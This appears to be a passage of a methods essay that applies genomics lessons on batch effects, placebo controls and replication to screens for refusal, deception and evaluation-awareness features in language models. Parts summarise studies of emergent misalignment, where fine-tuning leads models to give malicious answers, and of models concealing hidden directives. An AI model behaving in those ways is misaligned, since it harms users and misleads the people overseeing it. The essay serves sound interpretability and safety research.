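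A cruder approach uses principal components. The first component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Plotting the samples along the first few components and coloring them by date is a good way to detect a batch effect. Some early methods also subtracted components from the data. Zhang and colleagues warn that this commonly removes the biological signal too, because these methods find the components without using the group labels.

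Better algorithms haven't solved the problem of complete overlap. In *Revisiting batch effect correction*, Harrar and Shaham (2026) still describe batch correction as ill-defined, and say it is an open question what assumptions would guarantee recovery of the true biological signal. Their method trains a neural network to encode each sample without revealing its batch. They prove that under ideal conditions the encoding keeps all the biological information, but the proof assumes that biology and batch are independent. If all the patients are in one batch and all the controls are in another, an encoding that hides the batch must also hide the disease.

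### False confidence after a correction

Partial overlap causes a less obvious problem. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) show in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* that removing batch effects before testing for group differences can make chance differences look significant. The correction relies on estimates of the batch effects, and in an unbalanced design, an error in an estimate shifts one group more than the other. The later test does not account for this error, so its standard errors are too small.

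For two groups with $n_A$ and $n_B$ samples in total, the cleaned data are worth $\nu = \sum_i \nu_i$, while the later test assumes

$$\nu_0 = \frac{1}{1/n_A + 1/n_B}$$

$\nu$ and $\nu_0$ are equal only if every batch has the same proportions of the two groups. Otherwise $\nu$ is smaller, and the test's t-value is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{\nu_0/\nu}$.

The same thing can happen with prompts. Suppose that 90% of 1,000 refused requests and 10% of 1,000 answered ones are about weapons. Treating the two topics as batches gives $\nu = 90 + 90 = 180$ and $\nu_0 = 500$. If a researcher subtracts the estimated effect of topic from every latent and then runs ordinary t-tests, the t-values will therefore be 1.67 times too large, and about 24% of null latents will pass at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction doesn't fix this. In a dictionary of 65,536 null latents, about 200 would pass a threshold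 that should let through 0.05 on average. Using ten times as many prompts would not change these error rates, because $\nu_0/\nu$ depends only on the proportions.

Nygaard and colleagues tested ComBat on random numbers, which contain no real differences. When the design was unbalanced and ComBat was set to preserve the group difference, the test produced too many small p-values. Larger samples didn't help when the simulated batch effects varied between genes.

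They also reanalyzed two published experiments. One compared the multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone with a generic version, using 17 chips that each held six samples. Several chips had only one of the two drugs. ComBat followed by a test found 2,011 genes that differed, while a single model that included the chip as a variable found 11. The drug study's team replied that the result depends heavily on data preparation, and that several other methods suited to unbalanced designs also find far more than 11 genes. The true number is in dispute, but this doesn't affect the check with random numbers.

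In the second experiment, which had 30 samples in three batches, the count fell from 1,003 probes (the individual measurements on a chip) to 377. The groups were slightly unbalanced, so by the formula above the t-values should have been only about 3% too large. Imbalance therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole drop. ComBat also rescales the data, which may explain part of the drop.

The safest course is to run a single analysis that includes batch as a variable, which *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* calls a one-step method. If that is impossible, Nygaard and colleagues suggest treating the results as a ranked list of candidates and paying less attention to the p-values. This would suit a feature screen in which researchers test every candidate further, but they could no longer state a false discovery rate.

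### Perfect accuracy on held-out data

Cross-validation doesn't protect against batch effects either. In cross-validation, a researcher splits a dataset into parts, trains a classifier on all but one, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. This detects classifiers that have memorized noise. But if the whole dataset has the same confound, the test part has it too.

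Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, measured how much batch effects can bias cross-validation estimates of a classifier's error rate. They randomly assigned samples from real gene-expression data to two groups and added an artificial batch effect to some of the genes. No gene truly differed between the groups, so no classifier could do better than guessing on new data, and all four types they tried had an error rate of about 50% there. Cross-validation also gave about 50% when each batch had equal shares of both groups. The estimate fell as the overlap between batch and group grew, and reached zero when the overlap was complete.

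Running ComBat first did not remove the bias when the overlap was intermediate or strong. With complete overlap, cross-validation was biased in the opposite direction, often giving an error rate far above 50%. ComBat had made each gene's average equal in the two groups across the whole dataset, so a gene that was slightly higher in group 2 in the training data had to be lower in group 2 in the test data, and the classifier predicted the wrong group. A cross-validated AUROC well below 0.5 can be a sign that someone centered the data before splitting them.

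Soneson and colleagues also simulated data with real group differences. In these data, cross-validation was accurate and ComBat improved the classifiers when batch and group overlapped only slightly. So correction is worthwhile when the design is nearly balanced.

*Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* reports a similar outcome in real patients. Its classifiers used RNA from blood platelets to detect breast cancer. The researchers saw a clear batch effect from the hospital of origin, which they could not correct without making the classifiers worse. They then tested two classifiers blind on 73 new participants from a single hospital and got AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.54. Both results are consistent with guessing, though the uncertainty is wide with so few participants.

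Probes can fail in the same way. Wang and colleagues trained a harmfulness probe that failed on a new collection of harmful requests. A high score on held-out prompts is therefore weak evidence that a feature tracks the behavior, unless those prompts come from sources absent from the training data.

### What carries over to prompts

The practice of recording where data came from applies directly to prompt datasets. Critics could identify the batch effects in the population study and the mouse study only because the raw files still contained dates and machine identifiers. Merging a prompt dataset's sources into one file usually removes this kind of information. Researchers could publish each text with its source collection, the person or model that wrote it, the template and the system prompt.

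The comparison within the European samples is also easy to apply to language models. Suppose the refused requests come from a collection of attacks and the answered ones from a collection of ordinary instructions. The model will probably answer some of the attacks. Comparing these with the ordinary instructions keeps the behavior constant while the source changes. If a candidate refusal latent differs as much in this comparison as in the original, it probably tracks the source. The check is imperfect because the attacks the model answers may be milder than those it refuses.

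ComBat is a poor fit for SAE latents because it assumes normally distributed noise, while a latent is exactly zero on most texts. Subtracting a batch shift would also give the latent a nonzero value on texts where it never fired. A permutation test avoids these problems by comparing refused with answered requests within each source and shuffling labels only among texts from that source. It doesn't produce the false confidence that Nygaard and colleagues describe, but it can't use sources that contain only one kind of request.

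Subtracting principal components is riskier for a behavior than for a gene study, because researchers usually collect equal numbers of texts with and without the behavior. Measure activations along some direction in units of the standard deviation within each set. If the two sets differ by $d$ units, the variance along that direction is

$$1 + \frac{d^2}{4}$$

For $d = 4$ the variance is 5, so the direction may well be among the first few components. Subtracting those components would then remove the behavior along with any batch effects. This is more likely when the model represents the behavior more strongly.

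Surrogate variable analysis avoids this by first subtracting what the label explains, but that step also hides some confounds. If 90% of the refused requests are about weapons, topic still varies among them, and the method may find it. If all of them are about weapons and none of the answered ones are, topic doesn't vary within either set, so subtracting the label's effect also removes the average difference between topics.

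Batch effects in genomics also differ from those in language models because they are measurement errors. A gene may appear more active in samples processed on one day even though its activity was the same. Language model activations have almost no measurement error, and a latent that responds to multiple-choice formatting is detecting a real property of the text. The mistake is only in treating that latent as related to refusal. To correct for it, researchers therefore have to decide which properties belong to the behavior, and they cannot use a statistical method to make that decision.

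If batch and condition overlap completely in a finished gene study, the data can't separate their effects. With language models, researchers can often fix the same problem by writing more prompts. For example, a researcher who finds that every refused request is a blunt command and every answered one is a polite question can rewrite both sets and rerun the model within minutes.

Rewriting has limits too. If one model rewrites only the refused requests, its style becomes a new batch effect, so both sets should go through the same rewriting. Rewriting also can't change some properties without changing the behavior. Models refuse a request largely because of what it asks for, so rewriting a request for a bomb recipe to ask for a bread recipe in the same style removes the reason to refuse.

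## Designing contrasts and controls that isolate the behavior

Rewriting a request can remove the reason to refuse it, so many researchers keep the prompt fixed and vary the response instead. When they can't, they can collect examples of every combination of behavior and confound, or run extra comparisons that should yield no features if the screening method works.

### Matched pairs

Many models refuse a borderline request on some attempts and answer it on others. If a researcher samples both kinds of response to the same request, the contrasting datasets won't differ in the request's topic, length, format or author.

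Researchers also construct contrasting pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions and appends either the answer that matches a behavior or the one that doesn't, so the two inputs differ only in the answer. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses a model's responses to the same 20 questions under five system prompts that elicit a behavior and five that elicit a contrasting one. For *VSPO* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each of a small model's responses in two opposite directions. Because Claude wrote both versions, its style also cancels out when they are contrasted.

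When both members of a pair share the same prompt, their activations are identical until the response begins, because a model computes each activation from the tokens up to that point. A screen on the last token before the response would therefore give every latent a difference of zero. These pairs can reveal features that are active while the model refuses, but not features that dispose it to refuse before it starts writing. To find those, the researcher has to compare different prompts, which reintroduces the confounds.

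Matched pairs also can't separate the behavior from wording that always accompanies it. If every refusal contains an apology and no answer does, a latent for apologies looks just like a latent for refusal.

The same problem affects the 16 pairs of prompts in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Each pair presents one task either as a request for help or as an evaluation, with matched style, length and topic. The evaluation versions use wording such as explicit references to a benchmark or test, and a feature that only detects those words would separate the pairs equally well, although according to the paper the resulting probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features. Sixteen pairs would also be far too few for screening many features, because among 65,536 null features that vary continuously, about two would differ in the same direction in all 16 pairs by chance.

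### Crossed designs

A crossed design separates two properties by including all four combinations. To separate refusal from harmfulness, the researcher needs both refused and answered examples of harmful and benign requests. Suppose a latent has the following average activations (the numbers are invented).

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Benign request | 0.15 | 0.10 |

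The usual contrast compares refused harmful requests with answered benign ones. It gives $0.90 - 0.10 = 0.80$, which might well put the latent near the top of a ranking. To find the average effect of refusal, the researcher compares refused with answered requests within each row:

$$\frac{(0.90 - 0.80) + (0.15 - 0.10)}{2} = 0.075$$

The average effect of harmfulness comes from comparing harmful with benign requests within each column:

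$$\frac{(0.90 - 0.15) + (0.80 - 0.10)}{2} = 0.725$$

These two effects always add up to the usual contrast. Harmfulness therefore accounts for 91% of the difference that made this look like a refusal latent.

A crossed design estimates each average effect as precisely as a simple two-group comparison with the same total number of texts. With 100 requests in each cell and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.03. This gives a t-value of 24 for the effect of harmfulness and 2.5 for the effect of refusal. A t-value of 2.5 is far too small to stand out among 65,536 latents. The effect of refusal is larger for harmful requests (0.10) than for benign ones (0.05), but estimating that difference with the same precision would take four times as many texts.

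The same arithmetic applies to the probes that Devbunova trained to detect evaluations. The prompts covered all four combinations of context (evaluation or ordinary use) and format (benchmark or free-form). After training on the usual contrast, format changed the share of prompts that the probe flagged by an average of 97 percentage points, and context changed it by 2. After training on all four combinations, context changed it by 96 points and format by 3. However, both sets of ordinary requests came from one dataset and the evaluation prompts came from others, so the measured effect of context may still partly reflect differences between the datasets.

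When two properties always occur together in a dataset, researchers may have to write examples that separate them. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) concerns system prompts that give a model a persona and a hidden directive. In the original design, every harmless directive fit the persona and every harmful one conflicted with it, so a model that treated them differently could be reacting to the harm or to the mismatch. The researchers therefore wrote harmful directives that fit the persona and harmless ones that didn't, keeping the domain, user prompt and format fixed.

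Rewriting texts can introduce new confounds. Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite ordinary requests in a benchmark format, and some of the rewrites included filled-in answers. After Devbunova removed those answers, the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the original probe flagged rose from 55–70% to 94–95%.

### When the model decides which cell a prompt belongs to

A researcher can choose the format of a request but not whether the model refuses it. In studies of refusal, such as the one by Joad and colleagues, the model's own responses usually determine the labels, so the groups being compared can differ greatly in size. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that Olmo-3-7B-Base, a small open model, refused 56.3% of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest and 5.5% of the 250 safe ones. Of the unsafe prompts, it therefore refused about 113 and did not refuse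 87; of the safe prompts, it refused about 14 and did not refuse 236. If activations vary equally in all four groups, the 14 refused safe prompts contribute about three quarters of the variance in the estimated effect of refusal. The model would probably refuse ordinary requests even less often, because the safe prompts in XSTest resemble unsafe ones.

The prompts in the rarer cells are also unusual. A harmful request that the model answers is probably milder or vaguer than one it refuses. A benign request that it refuses probably sounds dangerous, like a question about how to kill a computer process. So refused requests look more harmful than answered ones even within a row of the table.

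Differences in harmfulness within each category could explain the whole refusal effect in the example. Suppose the latent measures only how harmful a request looks. If the harmful requests that the model refuses look slightly more harmful than those it answers (0.90 against 0.80), and the same holds for benign requests (0.15 against 0.10), the latent would produce the same table. The average effect of 0.075 would then be leftover confounding by harmfulness.

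One remedy is to match requests within each row on how severe they look. Another is to use requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) does the opposite in one of its contrasts. It generated 25 responses to each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts and kept a prompt only if at least 80% of its responses clearly refused or at least 80% clearly complied. This makes the labels reliable, but it discards the prompts that could best supply matched pairs, and it probably leaves two groups that differ more in severity. The study's other contrast sorts individual chains of thought (the reasoning the model writes before it answers), which avoids some of the problem because one prompt can yield both refusing and complying chains.

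### Contrasts that should find nothing

A placebo contrast compares two sets of texts that don't differ in the behavior. The researcher runs the entire screen on them, and any latent it selects is either a false positive or responds to some other difference between the sets.

The simplest placebo splits one class, such as 1,000 answered requests, into two halves. If the requests come from 20 templates and the researcher assigns each request at random, every template will appear in both halves and its quirks will mostly cancel. The placebo could then show no difference between the halves even if the real screen has far too few templates. Assigning whole templates to one half or the other would expose the problem. Squair and colleagues similarly exposed the false discoveries in single-cell genomics by splitting whole samples instead of individual cells.

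Another placebo varies only the confound, as when a researcher checks a candidate refusal latent by comparing answered attacks with ordinary instructions.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) goes further and subtracts the result of such a placebo from the real result. To test whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training, Braun measured how well a probe could tell them from similar questions the model had not seen. Any difference in style would also help the probe, so Braun split the unseen questions into two groups with different surface properties and measured how well a probe separated those. In one set of simulations with no true effect, subtracting this placebo result cut the false positive rate from 72% to 5%.

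The placebo has to include as many texts as the real comparison. When Braun used half as many, the false positive rate in one simulation rose from 7% to 22%. The placebo result is also an estimate with its own error. On real models, its standard deviation across random splits was 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the shuffled-label results. Accounting for this raised the study's only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. A researcher who subtracts a placebo score from each latent's real score would have to allow for the same kind of error.

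A third option is to use an unrelated dataset as a control, as the researcher who screened for concealment did. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) applies this idea to models deliberately trained to have a quirk. A judge scored how many of a model's top SAE features related to its quirk. To estimate the score expected by chance, or noise floor, the researchers applied the same judge to models with unrelated quirks. Each estimate used only seven control scores, and some estimated floors were above all seven while others were below several. A few control results can reveal a badly broken method, but they can't set a precise threshold.

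A screen might also find nothing in a placebo test because it is too weak to detect any effect. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes a tool for analyzing DNA and RNA sequences, therefore uses both shuffled labels and a planted signal, which consists of artificial labels computed from five known features. An empty result is informative only if the method recovers a planted effect of similar size.

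Even a method that passes its placebo tests can select features whose interpretation is wrong. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained SAEs on small Pythia models and labeled each latent with the next token most overrepresented when it fired. It accepted a latent if that token was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 null features, including random directions and scrambled latents, failed this test. But among the strongest latents that passed, ablation affected the prediction of the latent's own token more than other predictions in only 45% of cases, compared with 0.5% for control latents with similar activity. Ablation can miss real effects, so the other 55% aren't necessarily mislabeled. Still, rejecting 16 fairly easy nulls provides little evidence about how many of the accepted features are labeled correctly.

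The meaning of "false positive" can also vary. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 0% for its method of comparing two models, but it counts a false positive only when none of the latents selected for a model has a causal effect, which most people would call a miss. In most cases, only the top-ranked latent caused the behavior, and the other candidates had no systematic effect.

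### Subtracting a reference model

When the contrast is between two models, the choice of reference model determines which differences cancel out. One such contrast is used to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) makes a model misbehave on topics far from that data. For example, a model trained to give subtly bad medical advice may give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

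*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looks for the responsible latents by subtracting the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned model. However, any training on medical data would change some latents for medicine and for the style of the answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, therefore fine-tuned a reference model on benign data from the same domain. They ranked each latent $i$ by

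$$\Delta_i = Z_i^{\text{mis}} - Z_i^{\text{align}}$$

where $Z_i$ is its average activation in the misaligned or the reference model over the same 44 prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had generated both the harmful and the benign training data, so the effects of domain and authorship should mostly cancel.

Vetter and colleagues did this for four models and three domains (medicine, law and computer security), and read the labels of the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Most of these latents still had no apparent connection to alignment and tracked things like conversation structure, particular tokens and prompt format. The rest were more promising, with latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation rising and latents for refusal and safety falling.

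The team then used the labels to choose about 30 candidates per model. Of these, 20% made the benign models misaligned when used for steering, but a latent's rank by $\Delta_i$ did not predict whether it would work. Latents drawn at random from the same top 200 almost never worked, so the labels added information that the ranking lacked.

There may be many irrelevant latents partly because each comparison involves only one training run on each side. Using more prompts would give a more precise measure of the difference between these two models, but it wouldn't show how much of that difference comes from random variation between training runs. A suitable placebo would compare two benign models trained with different random seeds. Vetter and colleagues partly addressed this problem by prioritizing latents that shifted in several domains.

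*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) matches its reference models more closely. For 12 of the 13 harmful datasets, the benign version has the same prompts with aligned answers, and the models trained on the two versions start from the same seed. The benign models scored near zero on induced misalignment, which is good evidence that the test questions don't cause the bad behavior. Domingues and colleagues add that training randomness cannot explain a difference between the two models. That seems too strong, because they trained each model only once and a different seed could have changed the size of the difference.

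Without a well-matched reference, a comparison of models may find real but irrelevant changes. In one test, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) applied its two model-comparison methods to a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume its user was female. Neither method found this assumption. The SAE method instead found that the original model gave more structured explanations with clearer transitions, a difference that was a real side effect of the fine-tuning.

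### Testing against randomized networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis of the time didn't correct for the number of tests, it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised 2026) argues that interpretability has the same problem and a deeper one.

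In their own version of the dead salmon experiment, the researchers replaced the weights of BERT, an older Google language model, with random numbers. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for correlations with whether the review was positive. Several were significant at the 0.05 level. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

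The correlations are chance findings. According to the paper, a correction for multiple tests was left out on purpose, and the correlations probably wouldn't survive one. The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss as chance, because even a random network gives different words different activations, and averaging these over a sentence retains information about which words are in it. A probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews even if the network computes nothing about sentiment.

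The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with randomized ones instead of with guessing. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ networks with random weights and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T$ is the score on the trained network and $T_b$ the score on randomized network $b$. Twenty randomized networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

The researchers compared probes on trained models with probes on 100 randomized networks for three tasks. For sentiment, now with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomized networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomized networks. In the third task, probes used Pythia-160M's representations of place names to predict latitude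 and longitude. Here the researchers randomized everything except the initial token vectors. Probes on those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, while probes after the randomized layers explained about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the randomized layers.

The test removes findings that depend only on information already present in the words. A layer that fails it may still contain the information, but there is no evidence that training put it there. The choice of randomization also affects what a researcher can conclude. Randomly rotating the activations, for example, takes very little compute. But a linear probe retrained on the rotated activations should do about as well as before, so rotation can test only claims about particular directions.

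Comparing a trained model with a random network does not remove confounds. If all the refused requests are about weapons, the trained model will probably represent weapons better than the random network does, and a weapons latent will be mistaken for a refusal latent.

The deeper problem, according to the paper, is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit all the observations equally well. Better statistics or more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. The paper's example is a tiny network whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. One explanation is that the network works through $A$ alone, and another is that it works through $B$ alone. Both predict every output correctly and are equally simple, so preferring simpler explanations doesn't help.

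Intervening on the nodes shows which explanation is correct. If the researcher sets $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the explanation with only $B$ gets wrong. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out the explanation with only $A$, leaving the one that includes both nodes. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate the possible explanations.

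Complete confounding in a dataset contrast is a simple case of the same problem. A crossed design resolves it by adding texts on which a refusal feature and a weapons feature would behave differently. The argument undermines the step from "this latent differs between the datasets" to "this is the model's refusal feature". It doesn't affect a screen that reports only the average difference between two datasets, because that difference is identifiable.

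### Random networks and random dictionaries

SAEs can also produce convincing latents when there is little to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model label 100 latents per SAE, then tested how well each label predicted where its latent fires. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. When they replaced each token's vector with random noise, the scores fell to near chance, which suggests that the latents in the random networks mostly reflected the words in the input.

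In random networks, the latents stayed specific to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas in trained networks they became less token-specific in later layers. A label that predicts a latent's activations well is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the concept, especially if the latent fires on a single word.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized parts of the SAE and left the language model intact. It froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point. The table compares these baselines with fully trained SAEs.

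| Measure | Random baseline | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In one experiment, researchers tested four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three types explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

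The baseline that matched trained SAEs on interpretability could still learn a lot, so the match is weaker evidence against SAEs than a match with fully random directions would be. This baseline limited how far its directions could move, requiring each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Under that limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any target at right angles to its start, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

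More recent comparisons favor trained SAEs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports that trained SAEs reconstructed a vision model's activations better than SAEs with random decoders, and with fewer active latents. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predictions about clinical trials, SAE latents scored higher on measures of interpretability than an equal number of random directions. Training an SAE therefore seems to help, but how much depends on the baseline and the measure.

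A random dictionary can also serve as a control for a screen. Korznikov and colleagues mainly used a model whose activations have 2,304 entries, with an SAE of 73,728 latents. Suppose the two datasets lie ten standard deviations apart along the best direction, and activations vary equally in all directions. The best 100 of 73,728 random directions would then have an average Cohen's $d$ of about 0.7. Ma and colleagues reported averages of 0.68 to 1.04 for the top 100 latents in their screens for reasoning. Real activations don't vary equally in all directions, so a researcher should run the same contrast on an actual random dictionary before treating a $d$ of this size as evidence for a particular latent.

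## Replicating a feature on new data, dictionaries and models

A candidate that survives these controls still comes from one dataset, one dictionary and one model. Geneticists now expect a finding to replicate on new data before they believe it, because many of their earlier findings did not.

### How genetics came to require replication

Before geneticists could measure whole genomes cheaply, they studied candidate genes. They chose a gene with a plausible link to a disease, such as a serotonin gene for depression, and compared how often patients and healthy people carried a particular variant. *Genetics in psychiatry* reports that in 2002 Hirschhorn and colleagues surveyed 600 positive results and examined 166 that other researchers had followed up. Only six replicated in at least 75% of the later studies. More than half of the rest replicated at least once, and a later pooled analysis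 supported 8 of 25 associations, though with very modest effects.

Depression was a particularly bad case. By 2013, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link to it. *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists pooled analyses for 26 of them. Seven were significant at the 0.05 level, compared with the one or two expected by chance. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019) then tested the 18 most studied genes in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. It found no clear evidence for any of them, and as a group they were no more associated with depression than other genes were. Pooling published studies doesn't help much if journals mostly publish positive results.

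When laboratories began testing hundreds of thousands of variants at once, they adopted a common threshold of $p < 5 \times 10^{-8}$. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* credits it to Risch and Merikangas and explains it as a Bonferroni correction for one million independent tests. One million is the estimated number of independent common variants in the genome. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* gives a figure of about 900,000 for people of European descent, based on about 150 independent tests per 500,000 letters of DNA and about 6,000 such stretches in the genome. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, used permutation tests on British data and found a similar threshold of $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$.

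This threshold depends on the genome, not on how many variants a study measured, so a laboratory can't loosen it by testing fewer variants. Interpretability has no equivalent threshold, because different SAEs divide the same activations into different numbers of latents.

In *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (2007), a working group convened by two US research institutes set out criteria for a replication. The new study should be large enough to distinguish the proposed effect from no effect, preferably using independent data. It should examine the same trait in a similar population, starting with the original study's statistical model. The effect should have the same direction and a similar size, and involve the same variant or one almost perfectly correlated with it. For a feature screen, this means fixing the latent, layer, token position, pooling rule and score before looking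 at the new texts.

A genetic replication must find the same variant, not just the same gene. Researchers linked the gene DTNBP1 to schizophrenia in Irish families, and European studies then claimed to confirm the link, but each study reported different risk variants. Similarly, a second team that finds a different deception latent in the same model has not replicated the first team's latent.

### Why selected effects shrink

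The working group also describes the winner's curse, in which an effect looks smaller each time researchers measure it again. This happens even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a feature has a true z-value of $\mu$, meaning that its z-value would average $\mu$ over many repetitions of the screen. In any one screen, the observed value is $\mu$ plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the researcher keeps the feature only when its value exceeds a cutoff $c$, the average value among the screens that keep it is

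$$\mu + \frac{\phi(c-\mu)}{1-\Phi(c-\mu)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the distribution below $x$. A Bonferroni correction for 65,536 latents gives a cutoff of 4.95. A feature with a true value of 3 passes only if its error exceeds 1.95, which happens 2.6% of the time. Errors that large average 2.33, so the feature's measured value averages about 5.3 when it passes. A second measurement has a new error that averages zero, so its expected value is 3.

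| True z-value | Chance of passing | Average z-value when it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.0001% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 17% | 5.5 |
| 5 | 52% | 5.8 |
| 6 | 85% | 6.3 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 8.0 |

The values of strong features hardly shrink. But near the cutoff, a feature's true value is hard to estimate from its observed value, because a feature with a true value of 5 looks only slightly stronger than one with no association.

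*The projack* describes a study that tested 480,000 variants in 1,350 psoriasis patients and 1,400 controls. The researchers then measured ten of the most significant variants again in 5,000 patients and 5,000 controls. All ten associations were weaker the second time, though the strongest shrank comparatively little. According to *Power, false discovery rate and Winner’s Curse in eQTL studies*, Palmer and Pe'er looked at 100 published studies of traits measured on a scale and found that the winner's curse was a key reason significant results failed to replicate.

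The curse also distorts rankings by effect size. If a researcher ranks latents by the raw difference in average activation, those with noisy activations are more likely to reach the top by luck because their differences have larger errors. Comparisons between screens of different sizes are distorted too. With 100 texts on each side, a latent needs a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.7 to pass the cutoff of 4.95, while with 10,000 it needs only 0.07. A small screen can therefore produce only large estimates, even if all the true effects are small. The depression literature also reported large effects from samples far smaller than those of 2019.

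### Discovery and confirmation sets

The simplest remedy is to select candidates on a discovery set and measure them again on a confirmation set. Because the confirmation set played no part in the selection, its estimates are unbiased. A researcher who carries 20 candidates forward also corrects for only 20 tests, which lowers the cutoff from 4.95 to 3.02.

The confirmation set should usually be larger than the discovery set, as *Genome-Wide Association Studies* recommends. For example, the earlier feature had a true z-value of 3 but showed 5.3. A researcher who believes the 5.3 would calculate that about half as many texts as in the discovery set give an 80% chance of confirming the feature, but the real chance is 20%. Reaching 80% takes 1.7 times as many texts as the discovery set had. A researcher who plans from the inflated estimate may therefore discard a real feature because it failed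 to replicate.

Even with a good design, some real features are likely to fail confirmation. If ten candidates are all real and each has an 80% chance of confirmation, all ten will pass only 11% of the time. *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* argues that true associations can be very hard to replicate even in large, well-designed studies. A failed confirmation is strong evidence against a feature only if the confirmation set was large enough to detect an effect worth caring about.

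Splitting one dataset in half reduces statistical power. A feature with a true z-value of 5 on the full dataset has one of 3.5 on each half. It would pass the strict cutoff 52% of the time on the full data but 8% of the time on half of it. The researcher can recover some of the lost power by loosening the discovery cutoff to $p < 0.001$, which lets through about 66 null features to be removed at the confirmation stage. The feature then survives both stages about a third of the time. The working group preferred independent data partly because of this loss of power, and language model researchers can often generate new texts cheaply.

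More seriously, a random split repeats the confounds, because both halves have roughly the same imbalance in topic. The weapons feature from the earlier example had a t-value of 8.8 on the full dataset despite having nothing to do with refusal. Its t-value would be about 6.2 in each half, so it would pass the confirmation test almost every time. Keeping all the prompts from one template in the same half stops features that reflect the quirks of a single template from passing, but not features that reflect the quirks of the whole collection.

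### What each kind of replication rules out

A successful replication is evidence against an explanation only when the replication would have failed if that explanation were true. The table lists the main kinds of replication, starting with those that change the texts.

| What the researcher changes | What success counts against | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the same source | Chance | Any confound in that source |
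| A dataset that someone else built | Quirks of one source, such as its author or format | Confounds that both datasets share |
| Another way of eliciting the behavior | Features of one instruction or scenario | Anything else the scenarios have in common |
| Another SAE seed or width | Accidents in training one dictionary | Any confound in the texts |
| Another model | Peculiarities of one model | Any confound in the texts |

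Replicating a feature on an independently built dataset is a demanding test. Most of the reasoning latents that Ma and colleagues found in Gemma-3 with one dataset were not selected with another. But independent datasets can still share a confound. Nearly every set of refused requests consists mostly of harmful ones, so a harmfulness latent could be mistaken for a refusal latent on all of them.

Changing what leads the model to show the behavior can separate some of these explanations. If the deception candidates came from prompts that told a model to lie, a new dataset might give the model a reason to lie without mentioning lying. A latent that represents the instruction would then no longer distinguish deceptive responses from honest ones. Probes for deception are known to be sensitive to such changes.

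It makes sense to test a feature on new texts before trying a new dictionary or model, since this often takes less work and removes more of the likely errors. Tests on new dictionaries and models can't replace this step. A weapons latent, for example, would replicate easily across both, because any good SAE for any large language model probably has latents for weapons.

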